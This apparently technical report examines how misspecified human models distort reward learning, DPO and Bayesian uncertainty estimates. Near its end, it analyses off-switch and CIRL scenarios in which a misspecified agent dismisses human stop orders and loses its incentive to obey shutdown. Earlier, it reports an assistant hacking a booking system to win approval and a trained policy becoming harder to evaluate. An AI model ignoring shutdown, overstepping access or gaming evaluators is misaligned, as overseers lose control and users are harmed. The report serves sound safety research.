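Under the Bradley–Terry formula, reward gaps add up. If judges choose A over B 73% of the time, the gap between A and B is 1. If they also choose B over C 73% of the time, the gap between A and C is 2, and the formula predicts that they choose A over C 88% of the time. But judges who always know which response is better, and click the wrong button on 27% of pairs however large the difference in quality, would choose A over C only 73% of the time. No set of scores fits all three rates. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit has gaps of about 0.69 between neighbours, which predicts 67% for neighbouring pairs and 80% for A against C.

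The reward model still ranks the responses correctly in this example, but the gaps between their rewards are wrong. The size of these gaps matters when training balances higher reward against the penalty for diverging from the reference policy.

### Pooling people who disagree

The same problem can arise when every judge follows the formula exactly. Suppose response A is detailed and response B is brief. For 60% of judges the reward of A is higher by 2, and for the other 40% it is lower by 2. The larger group chooses A 88% of the time and the smaller group 12%. If the dataset does not record who belongs to which group, the pooled rate and the fitted gap are

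$$q = 0.6\times 0.881 + 0.4\times 0.119 = 0.576, \qquad \log\frac{q}{1-q} = 0.31.$$

The estimated reward gap of 0.31 looks precise, with a standard error of only 0.02 from 10,000 comparisons of this pair, but no individual has that gap. The estimate also depends on how many people the developer recruited from each group. Equal groups would give a gap of 0, and reversing their sizes would give −0.31.

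A gap of 0.31 suggests that people barely care which answer they get, when in fact everyone has a clear preference. Optimisation then amplifies the small majority's advantage. If the reference policy gives A and B equally often and the penalty strength is $\tau = 0.1$, the optimised policy gives A 96% of the time, so people who prefer B almost always get the answer they dislike.

The fitted gap is not the population average either, which is $0.6\times 2 - 0.4\times 2 = 0.4$. The two can even have opposite signs. If the larger group prefers A by 3 and the smaller group prefers B by 6, the average is −0.6, but the fitted gap is +0.29. A judge who already chooses B almost every time can't express a stronger preference by choosing it more often. (The average assumes that one unit of reward means the same in both groups, which their choices alone cannot establish.)

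With more than two responses, the pooled choices may not fit any reward. For example, a third response C could be even shorter than B, with rewards for A, B and C of 4, 2 and 0 in the larger group and 0, 2 and 4 in the smaller one. The pooled judges would then choose A over B 57.6% of the time, and B over C at the same rate. Under Bradley–Terry, those rates imply that they should choose A over C 64.9% of the time, but the actual rate is 59.6%.

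If the developer knows each judge's group, they can add it as an input so the model can learn each group's reward. They can do the same with the situation when one person's preferences depend on it, such as when someone wants brief answers at work and long ones at home. The developer still has to decide which reward to use for a new user whose group or situation is unknown.

### Labels that are wrong in the same direction

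*Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024), a talk on reward learning, describes an assistant that has to book a table at a full restaurant. It hacks the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and approves. If all judges see only the confirmation, they will all approve, and a reward model trained on their labels will learn to favour the hack, however many labels it has.

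Dragan also mentions an experiment by researchers at Berkeley, Anthropic and elsewhere on tasks whose true reward was known. After the policy was trained on human feedback, human evaluators rated it higher, but its actual performance fell. Its outputs had become harder for people to evaluate.

### How wrong can the model of a person be?

Researchers have studied wrong models of human choice most closely in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from that person's behaviour. The learner needs a behavioural model, a function $f$ that takes a reward function $R$ and returns the policy a person with that reward would follow. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality:

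$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big).$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\beta$ measures how consistently the person picks the better action. With two options, no later steps and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, suppose that the person actually behaves according to another function, $g$. The learner sees the policy $g(R^*)$ and returns some reward $R_h$ with $f(R_h) = g(R^*)$. To measure the error, they strip each reward function of the parts that cannot affect its ranking of policies, rescale what remains to unit length, and take half the distance between the results. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if the rankings are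 opposite. They call $f$ $\varepsilon$-robust to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold:

1. Whenever $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, the distance between $R_1$ and $R_2$ is at most $\varepsilon$.
2. Whenever $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, the distance is also at most $\varepsilon$.
3. Every policy that $g$ can produce is one that $f$ can produce.
4. $f$ and $g$ are different.

The first condition is the desired guarantee. The second requires the same accuracy when the behavioural model is correct, and the third ensures that the observed behaviour is always possible under the learner's model.

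For Boltzmann rationality, and for any other model in which equal policies imply equal rankings, Skalse and Abate prove that $f$ is $\varepsilon$-robust if and only if

$$g = f\circ t$$

for some transformation $t$ that moves every reward function by at most $\varepsilon$. In other words, the person must behave exactly as the learner assumes, but for a slightly different reward. A wrong value of $\beta$ passes this test completely. A learner who assumes $\beta = 1$ when the true value is 2 infers a reward twice as large, which ranks every policy correctly.

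Assuming the wrong discount factor can make the inferred reward badly wrong, however small the error. Suppose a person's true factor is 0.95 and the learner assumes 0.96. Suppose also that the learner's inferred reward includes a bonus of 960 for entering a certain room, a penalty of 40 for each further step spent there, and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving. At a discount factor of 0.96, these terms cancel. Someone who enters and leaves at the next step gets $960 - 0.96\times 1{,}000 = 0$, and someone who stays forever also gets 0. The terms therefore don't change the predicted behaviour, so the learner can't use the data to rule them out. At the true factor of 0.95, entering and leaving gives a total of $960 - 950 = 10$, and staying forever gives 200. If the person's other rewards are around 1, an agent that maximises the inferred reward at the true discount factor will go to the room and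 stay there. If the signs of the terms were reversed, the inferred reward would fit the person's behaviour equally well, but the agent would avoid the room.

The added terms are an example of potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, for any function $\Phi$. Under exponential discounting, shaping has no effect on behavior at the assumed discount factor, but at any other factor a large enough $\Phi$ can outweigh the rest of the reward. Skalse and Abate show that behavioral models unaffected by shaping at the assumed factor are not $\varepsilon$-robust to a wrong discount factor for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.5, provided that actions have some effect on what happens next. They prove a similar result for people whose beliefs about the effects of their actions differ even slightly from what the learner assumes.

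Skalse and Abate also consider small errors of any kind in the predicted policy. No continuous behavioural model, including Boltzmann rationality, guarantees an error below 1 in the inferred reward when the person's actual policy can differ from the prediction by an arbitrarily small amount. This is partly because people can be nearly indifferent between options. If someone chooses tea over coffee 50.1% of the time, an error of 0.2 percentage points in the model can reverse the inferred preference. The measure doesn't depend on the size of a reward, so reversing a slight preference counts as much as reversing a strong one. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the measure is demanding and that others might allow weaker guarantees. All these theorems concern the worst case, so they show that a guarantee is missing but provide little information about how often inference fails.

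### When inference degrades gently

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion under stronger assumptions. They too begin with a negative result, which is that when actions are continuous, for any dataset there is a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. They construct this person by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions in the dataset, a deviation they consider unlikely in practice.

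Their positive result measures error by the distance between the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$ and the true parameters $\theta^*$. It bounds the average squared error over datasets:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the person's actual behaviour, $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed behaviour, and the average on the right is over the states the person visits. The bound is proportional to the divergence between the two behaviours. Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the human model did not produce large errors in the reward in simulated grid worlds, in the game Lunar Lander, or with demonstrations from real people.

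The constant $c$ comes from the assumption of strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction of the reward parameters. If $c$ is 1, an average divergence of 0.01 limits the squared error to 0.02. If $c$ is 0.01, the limit is 2, which may be too large to be useful. Potential shaping at the assumed discount factor changes the reward without changing the predicted behaviour, so there is no curvature in that direction and $c$ would have to be 0. The positive theorem therefore excludes the case that the discount-factor result depends on. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which is rarely available, and leave open whether strong log-concavity usually holds.

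A learner can remove the invisible directions by allowing fewer reward functions, for example only those that depend on a few named features. But if the smaller class does not contain the true reward, this replaces one source of structural error with another.

### Can behaviour separate values from biases?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner can't infer both a person's reward and the behavioural model from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the reward and $p$ is a planner that maps the reward to behaviour. Observation can reveal at most the policy $p(R)$.

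Someone who smokes every morning may enjoy smoking and plan well, or may care only about health and give in to cravings. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy, because for any reward, some planner would produce that policy. Their proof assumes that the learner already knows what the person would do in every state, so observing the person further would not help.

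The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and find that three absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner simply produces the observed behaviour.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
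- The person gets −1 for doing what they do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The simplest explanations of a person's behaviour need little more than a description of the behaviour itself. An explanation that people would find reasonable is longer because it must also specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Even among reasonable explanations, reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of the reward it is given adds very little length. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish what someone wants from what they want to avoid. The argument depends somewhat on the programming language, since a contrived one could give the reasonable explanation the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and present the simplicity results as semi-formal.

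"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that the learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about values or rationality that it can't deduce from behaviour. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that they share such assumptions.

Most researchers who have replied accept this conclusion and try to supply the assumptions. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations on similar tasks and found it difficult without prior knowledge. Chan and colleagues (2021) showed that if the learner knows what kind of irrationality a person has, it can infer that person's reward more accurately than it could infer a perfectly rational person's.

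Another possible source is the common-sense knowledge in language models. Dragan described asking a model what people want as "really promising", but found in 2024 that the answers were inconsistent. One model was asked whether to make people merely think they were happy if real improvements were too costly. It answered no when it also had to explain its answer, and yes when it had to answer in one word.

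The problem also affects ordinary preference data. When judges favour confident answers, they may value confidence or be mistaking it for accuracy, and their choices are the same either way. The Bradley–Terry formula treats every consistent preference as part of the reward, so it counts confidence as valuable in both cases.

### Does skipping the reward model make things worse?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the exact solution of the penalised training objective, rearranged to give the reward:

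$$r(x,y) = \tau\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \tau\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in comparisons. Developers replace $\pi^*$ in the first term with the policy they are training, then put that term into the Bradley–Terry loss. The policy then also serves as a reward model, whose scores are called its implicit reward. If the policy can represent every possible distribution over responses, DPO has the same solution as first fitting a reward model and then optimising against it.

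Real policies can't represent every distribution. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO with unlimited data selects the implicit reward whose predicted choices are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair of responses by how often it appears in the data. They give an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses with probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It can therefore raise the first response above the third only by pushing the second, which is the best, below it. The reference policy has $\theta = 0$. With a penalty strength of $\tau = 5$, the results are:

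| Method | $\theta$ | Chance of the best response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between the first and third responses | 0.20 | 27% | 0.94 |
| DPO, equal numbers of all comparisons | −0.09 | 36% | 1.03 |
| Two-stage method with the correct reward | −0.11 | 37% | 1.04 |

With unbalanced data, DPO makes the policy worse than before training, even though every label comes from a Bradley–Terry judge. The two-stage method avoids this only because the example gives it the correct reward.

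Gopalan and colleagues also propose a correction, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable term for each response in the training data so that the fit no longer depends only on the rewards the policy can express. They trained the language model Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO's larger gain fits their explanation, but the extra terms may also have helped in other ways.

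Shi and colleagues compare the methods more generally. They assume Bradley–Terry judges, unlimited comparisons of responses drawn from the reference policy, and perfect optimisation. They judge each policy by its true reward minus the penalty for leaving the reference:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the ideal policy | Equal | DPO at least as good |
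| Policy cannot | Two-stage method at least as good | Either can be better |

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, an older model with 774 million parameters, using an online form of DPO that collects comparisons during training. They limited the policy by freezing half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its final layers. The two-stage method did better when only the policy was limited, and DPO did better when only the reward model was. When both were limited, the two-stage method did worse, which they attribute to a particularly weak reward model.

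They also argue that the policy usually has the harder task. A reward model only has to score a finished response, whereas a policy that writes one token at a time has to account for how each token affects the rewards of the responses it could lead to. A policy is therefore more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size. With limited data, DPO can also have larger parameter error, because the true reward may depend on a few features while the function the policy has to learn depends on many.

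The comparison is less clear when the judges' choices depart from the Bradley–Terry formula. Guo (2026), in the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, considers choice probabilities that differ from the formula by up to $\eta$. Guo states that DPO loses reward at least in proportion to $\eta$, while the two-stage method loses at most an amount proportional to $\eta^2$. In simulations with $\eta = 0.1$ and 500 items, DPO earned an average reward of 0.82. The two-stage method earned 0.89 with the largest reward model and 0.83 with the smallest.

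The theorem assumes that the class of reward models contains one very close to the truth, but fitting may not find it. Suppose the true reward gap between two responses is 2 and a tenth of the labels are coin flips. Judges then choose the better response 84% of the time, and any sufficiently flexible model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula learns a gap of 1.68. This error affects separate reward models and DPO's implicit reward equally. A quadratic advantage would require a way to correct the labels, which Guo's assumption does not provide.

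A bad reference policy can lead both DPO and two-stage RLHF to favour the worse of two responses. If the reference policy makes the worse response 100 times as likely as the better one, the true reward gap is 1, and $\tau = 0.5$, the ideal penalised policy still makes the worse response about 14 times as likely. With unlimited Bradley–Terry data and a fully flexible policy, the DPO loss is lowest at the same factor. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods have different objectives in such cases, because DPO rewards improvement over the reference policy even when the result still favours the worse response. But both methods have the same optimum in this example, so the problem comes from staying close to a bad reference policy, not from a difference between the methods.

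Another approach is to correct for a wrong preference model instead of choosing between the two methods. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) combines a preference model's predictions with a correction based on the observed choices and the reference policy. If the reference policy is known, the correction can remove the bias from a wrong preference model. But the method targets how often judges would prefer the new policy's responses, so the hacked restaurant booking will still count in the policy's favour if the judges approve of it.

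## What does Bayesian uncertainty measure when no model in the class is right?

A developer who cannot remove structural error might still hope to see it in the model's error bars. Bayesian inference is the standard way to get them. It starts from a prior $\pi(\theta)$, a probability distribution over the parameters that represents the developer's beliefs before seeing any data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability that each setting of the parameters gives to the observed labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$. The result is the posterior:

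$$\pi(\theta\mid y_{1:n}) \;\propto\; \pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^n p(y_i\mid\theta).$$

Each $\theta$ assigns a reward to a response, so the posterior gives an average reward and a spread around it. Researchers usually report the spread as the model's epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty from lack of knowledge rather than from noise in the labels. Kato, Tax and Loog (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, point out that much of the literature defines epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about a network's parameters. They add that papers on Bayesian neural networks rarely consider that the whole model class may be wrong.

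### Why the posterior narrows around a wrong model

Let $\theta^\circ$ be the parameters of the best-in-class model and $\theta$ any other setting. Dividing one posterior density by the other gives

$$\log\frac{\pi(\theta^\circ\mid y_{1:n})}{\pi(\theta\mid y_{1:n})} = \log\frac{\pi(\theta^\circ)}{\pi(\theta)} + \sum_{i=1}^n \log\frac{p(y_i\mid\theta^\circ)}{p(y_i\mid\theta)}.$$

The prior contributes a fixed amount. If $P_0$ is the true distribution of the labels, each observation adds, on average,

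$$\mathrm{KL}(P_0\,\|\,P_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(P_0\,\|\,P_{\theta^\circ}).$$

This is positive, because $\theta^\circ$ is the setting with the smallest divergence from the truth. The sum therefore grows in proportion to $n$, and the odds against $\theta$ grow exponentially. Only differences in divergence matter, so the posterior would narrow just as fast if every model in the class were worse by the same amount.

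For the judges who click the wrong button on 27% of pairs, the best Bradley–Terry fit puts the rate of choosing A over C at 79.7% instead of the true 73.1%. An alternative that sets both neighbouring gaps to 1 is exactly right for neighbouring pairs but much worse for A against C. If one of the three pairs is chosen at random for each comparison, each comparison adds 0.0165 on average to the log-odds of the best fit over this alternative. The expected log-odds correspond to 5 to 1 after 100 comparisons and about 15 million to 1 after 1,000.

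After 10,000 comparisons, the posterior standard deviation of the predicted rate is about 0.5 percentage points, so the true rate is 12 standard deviations away. After a million comparisons, it is more than 120 standard deviations away.

"Closest to the truth" here means closest to the distribution of labels, and a model can match that distribution perfectly while getting the reward wrong. For the judges split 60/40 between A and B, the fitted gap of 0.31 matches no individual judge's gap, but it reproduces the pooled choice rate exactly, so the KL divergence is zero.

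### What the sandwich covariance corrects

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem describes the shape of the posterior when there is a lot of data. Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart extended it to misspecified models in 2012. As Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein*, sets out in a review of the subject, the posterior comes to resemble a normal distribution,

$$\theta \mid y_{1:n} \;\approx\; \mathcal N\big(\hat\theta,\; D^{-1}\big), \qquad D = -\mathbb E\,\nabla^2\log p(Y\mid\theta^\circ),$$

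where $Y$ is the whole dataset and $\hat\theta$ is the maximum-likelihood estimate. The matrix $D$ measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves around its peak. If someone collected new datasets and refitted the model each time, however, $\hat\theta$ would scatter around $\theta^\circ$ with a different covariance,

$$D^{-1}VD^{-1}, \qquad V = \mathbb E\big[\nabla\log p(Y\mid\theta^\circ)\,\nabla\log p(Y\mid\theta^\circ)^{\top}\big].$$

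Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance because $V$ sits between two copies of $D^{-1}$. The two covariances agree when the model is right, since then $V=D$, but generally differ when it is wrong. The posterior can then be too narrow or too wide, even as a measure of uncertainty about $\theta^\circ$.

To prove the theorem, Kleijn and van der Vaart assume that the log-likelihood is nearly quadratic close to $\theta^\circ$ and that the posterior already concentrates there at a matching rate, according to *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019). *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) replaces the usual smoothness assumptions with the requirement that both the log-likelihood and the log of the prior be concave. A Bradley–Terry model that is linear in its parameters and has a normal prior meets that requirement.

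Repeated labels show what the correction is good for. Suppose a developer asks a language-model judge for every verdict four times, and the judge always repeats itself. The developer has 10,000 labels but only 2,500 separate judgements. A likelihood that treats the labels as independent gives a posterior with half the proper width. In this case $V = 4D$, so the sandwich covariance is four times $D^{-1}$ and the standard deviation doubles, as it should. (An estimate of $V$ has to group the copies together to achieve this.)

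For the judges who misclick, the labels are independent, and the sandwich raises the standard deviation of the predicted rate for A against C only from 0.54 to 0.56 percentage points, while the prediction is off by 6.6 points. The sandwich measures how far $\hat\theta$ is likely to be from $\theta^\circ$, which is parameter error, and does not include the distance from $\theta^\circ$ to the truth.

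### When the posterior is slow to find the best model

Even convergence to the best-in-class model can take far more data than expected. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, show this in a simple regression problem. A fair coin decides the type of each data point. On tails, the inputs are 50 independent normal variables, and the output is 0.1 times the sum of the first four plus noise with variance 1/20. On heads, every input and the output are exactly zero. The learner averages over 51 linear models, where model k uses the first k inputs, for k from 0 to 50. Its only mistake is to assume that the noise has the same variance everywhere. The four-input model contains the true regression function and is the closest to the truth in KL divergence.

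When the noise was constant, standard Bayesian inference did very well. With the zeros included, it favoured models with too many inputs, predicted badly and overestimated its own accuracy. It recovered only at very large sample sizes, and needed more data with 100 inputs than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen take this as strong evidence, though not proof, that it would never recover with infinitely many inputs.

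The zeros make the predictions worse, even though they lie exactly on the true regression line. In a version with polynomials and 100 data points, the same method worked well when given only the 50 or so noisy points. The problem comes from averaging many complicated curves that agree at zero and disagree elsewhere. The averaged prediction has little spread at zero and a lot elsewhere, which matches the data in a way no single model in the class can. The average therefore assigns the labels a higher probability than the best single model does, even though its central prediction is worse.

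Bochkina attributes the failure largely to the prior. But her calculation sets one of the prior's parameters to 40, whereas Grünwald and van Ommen set it to 1/40. They also found similar results with several other priors.

Their repair is to give the data less weight. The generalised posterior raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$, called the learning rate:

$$\pi_\eta(\theta\mid y_{1:n}) \;\propto\; \pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^n p(y_i\mid\theta)^{\eta}.$$

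With $\eta = 1$ this is the ordinary posterior, and with $\eta = 1/2$ each observation counts half. Their SafeBayes algorithm chooses $\eta$ by trying values from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order, computing the generalised posterior from the points so far and predicting the next one. It scores each prediction by the average loss of models drawn from the posterior. Ordinary Bayesian practice is to score the averaged prediction instead, which would again reward the mixture of curves. In their tests, scoring this way selected an $\eta$ close to 1 and did not help.

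In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose a learning rate of about 0.4. In the main experiment, it needed roughly twice as much data with the zeros as without them, which is reasonable when half the points carry little information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard Bayes.

A learning rate can also match the posterior's spread to the sandwich covariance. In the example with four copies of every verdict, $\eta = 1/4$ gives exactly the right width. With many parameters, one number usually can't match a full covariance matrix, and Bochkina reviews several compromises. But with any fixed $\eta$ above zero, a generalised posterior that works as intended still narrows around $\theta^\circ$ as data accumulate.

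### Putting structural error inside the posterior

To make the error bars reflect structural error, the developer has to add something to the model. Liu and colleagues add a discrepancy term $\delta(x)$ to a weighted combination of existing models $f_k$:

$$y = \sum_k \omega_k f_k(x) + \delta(x) + \varepsilon.$$

The term $\delta$ has a Gaussian process prior, which is a distribution over functions. The developer chooses a kernel, which determines how strongly the function's values at two inputs are related. Near the training data, the posterior for $\delta$ estimates and corrects the error that all the $f_k$ share. Far from the data, its average returns to zero and its spread returns to the prior's. Liu and colleagues used the method to combine three models of air pollution in eastern Massachusetts. If the posterior probability that the correction is positive is close to 0 or 1 at a location,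 that is evidence of a systematic error there.

Far from the data, then, the error bar is a number the developer chose. It plays the same role as the size limit on unmodelled dynamics in robust control and needs the same kind of justification. Estimating it from the training residuals is risky, as the straight line fitted to short answers shows. The kernel also has to define which inputs are similar. Distance on a map is a natural choice for pollution, but it is much less obvious how to measure the distance between two essays.

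Liu and colleagues also add a second nonparametric function that corrects the assumed shape of the noise. They prove that the model then learns the true distribution of the data, provided that distribution lies within the support of the enlarged prior. Such additions make the model class much larger, but the guarantee still requires the class to contain the true distribution.

Another option is to put a prior over several classes and average their predictions. The weights tend to move towards the right class if there is one. Otherwise they generally move towards the class containing the model closest to the true distribution in KL divergence, and the uncertainty between classes disappears even though all of them are wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen's learner failed while averaging over 51 classes.

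McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, change the inference itself. The ordinary posterior is the distribution $Q$ over parameters that minimises

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \int \log p_\theta(y_i)\,dQ(\theta) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi)}{n}.$$

As $n$ grows, the second term vanishes. The first is an average over parameters, and an average is lowest when all the weight sits on the best one. Their predictively oriented posterior moves the logarithm outside the integral:

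$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log \int p_\theta(y_i)\,dQ(\theta) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi)}{n}.$$

This objective scores the prediction averaged over $Q$, so $Q$ stays spread out whenever a mixture of models predicts better than any single one. In one test, a regression coefficient was +2 for half of the data points and −2 for the rest. The new posterior recovered both values, but a generalised posterior did not.

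How the developer collects the labels determines whether this would help with judges who disagree. If each judge compares A and B once, a 60/40 mixture of gaps of +2 and −2 predicts the same 57.6% preference rate as the single gap of 0.31, so the data fit both equally well. If each judge gives two independent verdicts and the dataset links them, the mixture predicts that the two verdicts will match 79% of the time, compared with 51% for the single gap. The posterior could then keep both groups of judges.

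McLatchie and colleagues' method is guaranteed to give calibrated predictions only if some mixture of the models reproduces the truth. The method also favors the kind of averaging that misled the learner in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment, so it better suits a developer who needs the whole distribution of choices than one who needs a single accurate reward. It is harder to compute because the posterior appears on both sides of its equation. *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (2026) derives an approximation that standard sampling methods can handle.

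### Bayesian reward models

A posterior over billions of parameters is too expensive to compute exactly, so most Bayesian reward models treat only a small part of the network as uncertain. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, describes the common design. A frozen language model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers $z$, called an embedding. The reward is $\theta^\top z$, and $\theta$ has a normal prior with covariance $\lambda^{-1}I$. The Laplace approximation then replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on its peak, whose inverse covariance is the curvature there:

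$$H = \sum_{i} w_i\,(z_i^+ - z_i^-)(z_i^+ - z_i^-)^\top + \lambda I, \qquad u(x,y) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}.$$

Here $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses, and $w_i$ is largest, at 1/4, when the model predicts that either response is equally likely to be preferred. The standard deviation $u$ is the error bar on the reward. Some designs apply the same approximation to a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, instead of the last layer.

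The error bar is large for a response whose embedding points in a direction along which the training pairs varied little, so it can help identify some unfamiliar responses. It is much less sensitive to a poor fit. Reversing every label would reverse the sign of the fitted $\theta$ but leave $H$, and therefore every error bar, unchanged. If the embedding omits something that matters to the reward, $H$ does not reflect it.

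RewardUQ follows earlier work in dropping the weights $w_i$ to save computation. This counts every comparison at least four times, which at least halves $u$ wherever the data outweigh the prior. For this method, RewardUQ tests intervals that extend only $0.5u$ on either side of the estimate. These are best read as practical bands that may perform well or badly, not as posterior probabilities.

The developers compared this Bayesian head with three methods that measure disagreement between several predictions. They started from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or from Skywork models with up to 8 billion, already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. They trained on three datasets of roughly 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench, a public benchmark. A prediction counted as confident if the intervals for the two responses did not overlap, and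 the ranking score rewarded confident correct predictions and penalised confident errors.

The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings but scored lower than an ensemble of small networks on the 62,000-comparison dataset. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods with a frozen language model did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model. This fits the formula for $u$, since the quality of the embedding limits everything computed from it. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which RewardUQ attributes to overconfidence.

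Calibration looked good. For the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, predicted preference probabilities differed from observed frequencies by less than 0.1 on average, and the bounds on those probabilities overshot by less than 0.01. Across all models, the overshoot was typically below 0.04. The bounds are somewhat loose because they combine the highest plausible reward for one response with the lowest for the other. When two responses are similar, the errors in their rewards largely cancel, so the true uncertainty about the difference is much smaller. The experiments also did not test training a policy against the rewards, where large structural errors are most likely to matter.

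A model can be well calibrated and still have structural error. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, calls a model epistemically calibrated if, among all cases for which it reports the same distribution of predictions, the outcome occurs as often as the average prediction implies. Hoarau proves that in such a model the spread of the predictions adds no information about the outcome beyond the average, so it cannot be a hidden measure of bias. The condition also applies to groups of cases, so errors on individual cases can cancel. In the 60/40 example, a model that predicts 57.6% for every judge is epistemically calibrated but wrong about each one.

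Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that standard measures of epistemic uncertainty are "fundamentally incomplete" because they leave out bias. They trained networks on a curve that oscillates quickly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is simple on the right. On the left, the networks smoothed over the oscillations but made similar predictions, so the reported epistemic uncertainty was low and their errors were counted as noise.

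The networks in that experiment were flexible enough to represent the curve, but regularisation, which favours simpler functions, kept them from fitting it. By this report's definitions, that bias is parameter error, since enough data would remove it. The posterior's spread can therefore miss part of the parameter error too. Jiménez and colleagues also retrained models on 20 fresh datasets, with 10 random starts each, to measure how much predictions vary. Every method they tested, including Bayesian ones, underestimated this variation. They advise treating such estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. Hoarau regards the two results as complementary: no method can estimate the total error, but a developer can still test whether the reported spread is reliable for groups of similar predictions.

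### Agents that defer because they are uncertain

Some proposals for safe AI rely on uncertainty about the reward to keep an agent under human control. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) considers an agent that can act or let a person decide whether it should. Let $U$ be the action's value to the person, where doing nothing is worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, deferring is worth $\mathbb E[\max(U,0)]$, which is never less than the expected value of acting or of doing nothing. The advantage comes entirely from the agent's uncertainty about the sign of $U$.

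The advantage of deferring shrinks quickly as the posterior narrows. If the agent's posterior for $U$ is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, deferring gains 0.083 over acting. With a standard deviation of 0.3 it gains only 0.00003, so even a slight penalty for asking would make the agent stop deferring. That is fine if the posterior has narrowed around the true value, but under misspecification it can narrow around 1 when the true value is −3.

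An explicit order to stop doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the agent's prior allows only $U=1$ and $U=3$, with equal probability, and the true value is −3. The agent expects a person to order a stop with probability $\sigma(-U)$, which allows for mistakes. That probability is 27% under $U=1$ and 5% under $U=3$, so each order to stop makes $U=1$ about 5.7 times more likely relative to $U=3$. The agent's estimate of $U$ falls from 2 towards 1 but never reaches 0, so it treats every order as a mistake and carries on. As the theory predicts, its posterior converges on $U=1$, the hypothesis in its class that comes closest to the person's behaviour.

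*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) presents scenarios in which errors in the agent's family of reward functions remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an agent tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing what it is. Carey built these small scenarios to make deference fail, so they show that it can fail this way but not how often it would.

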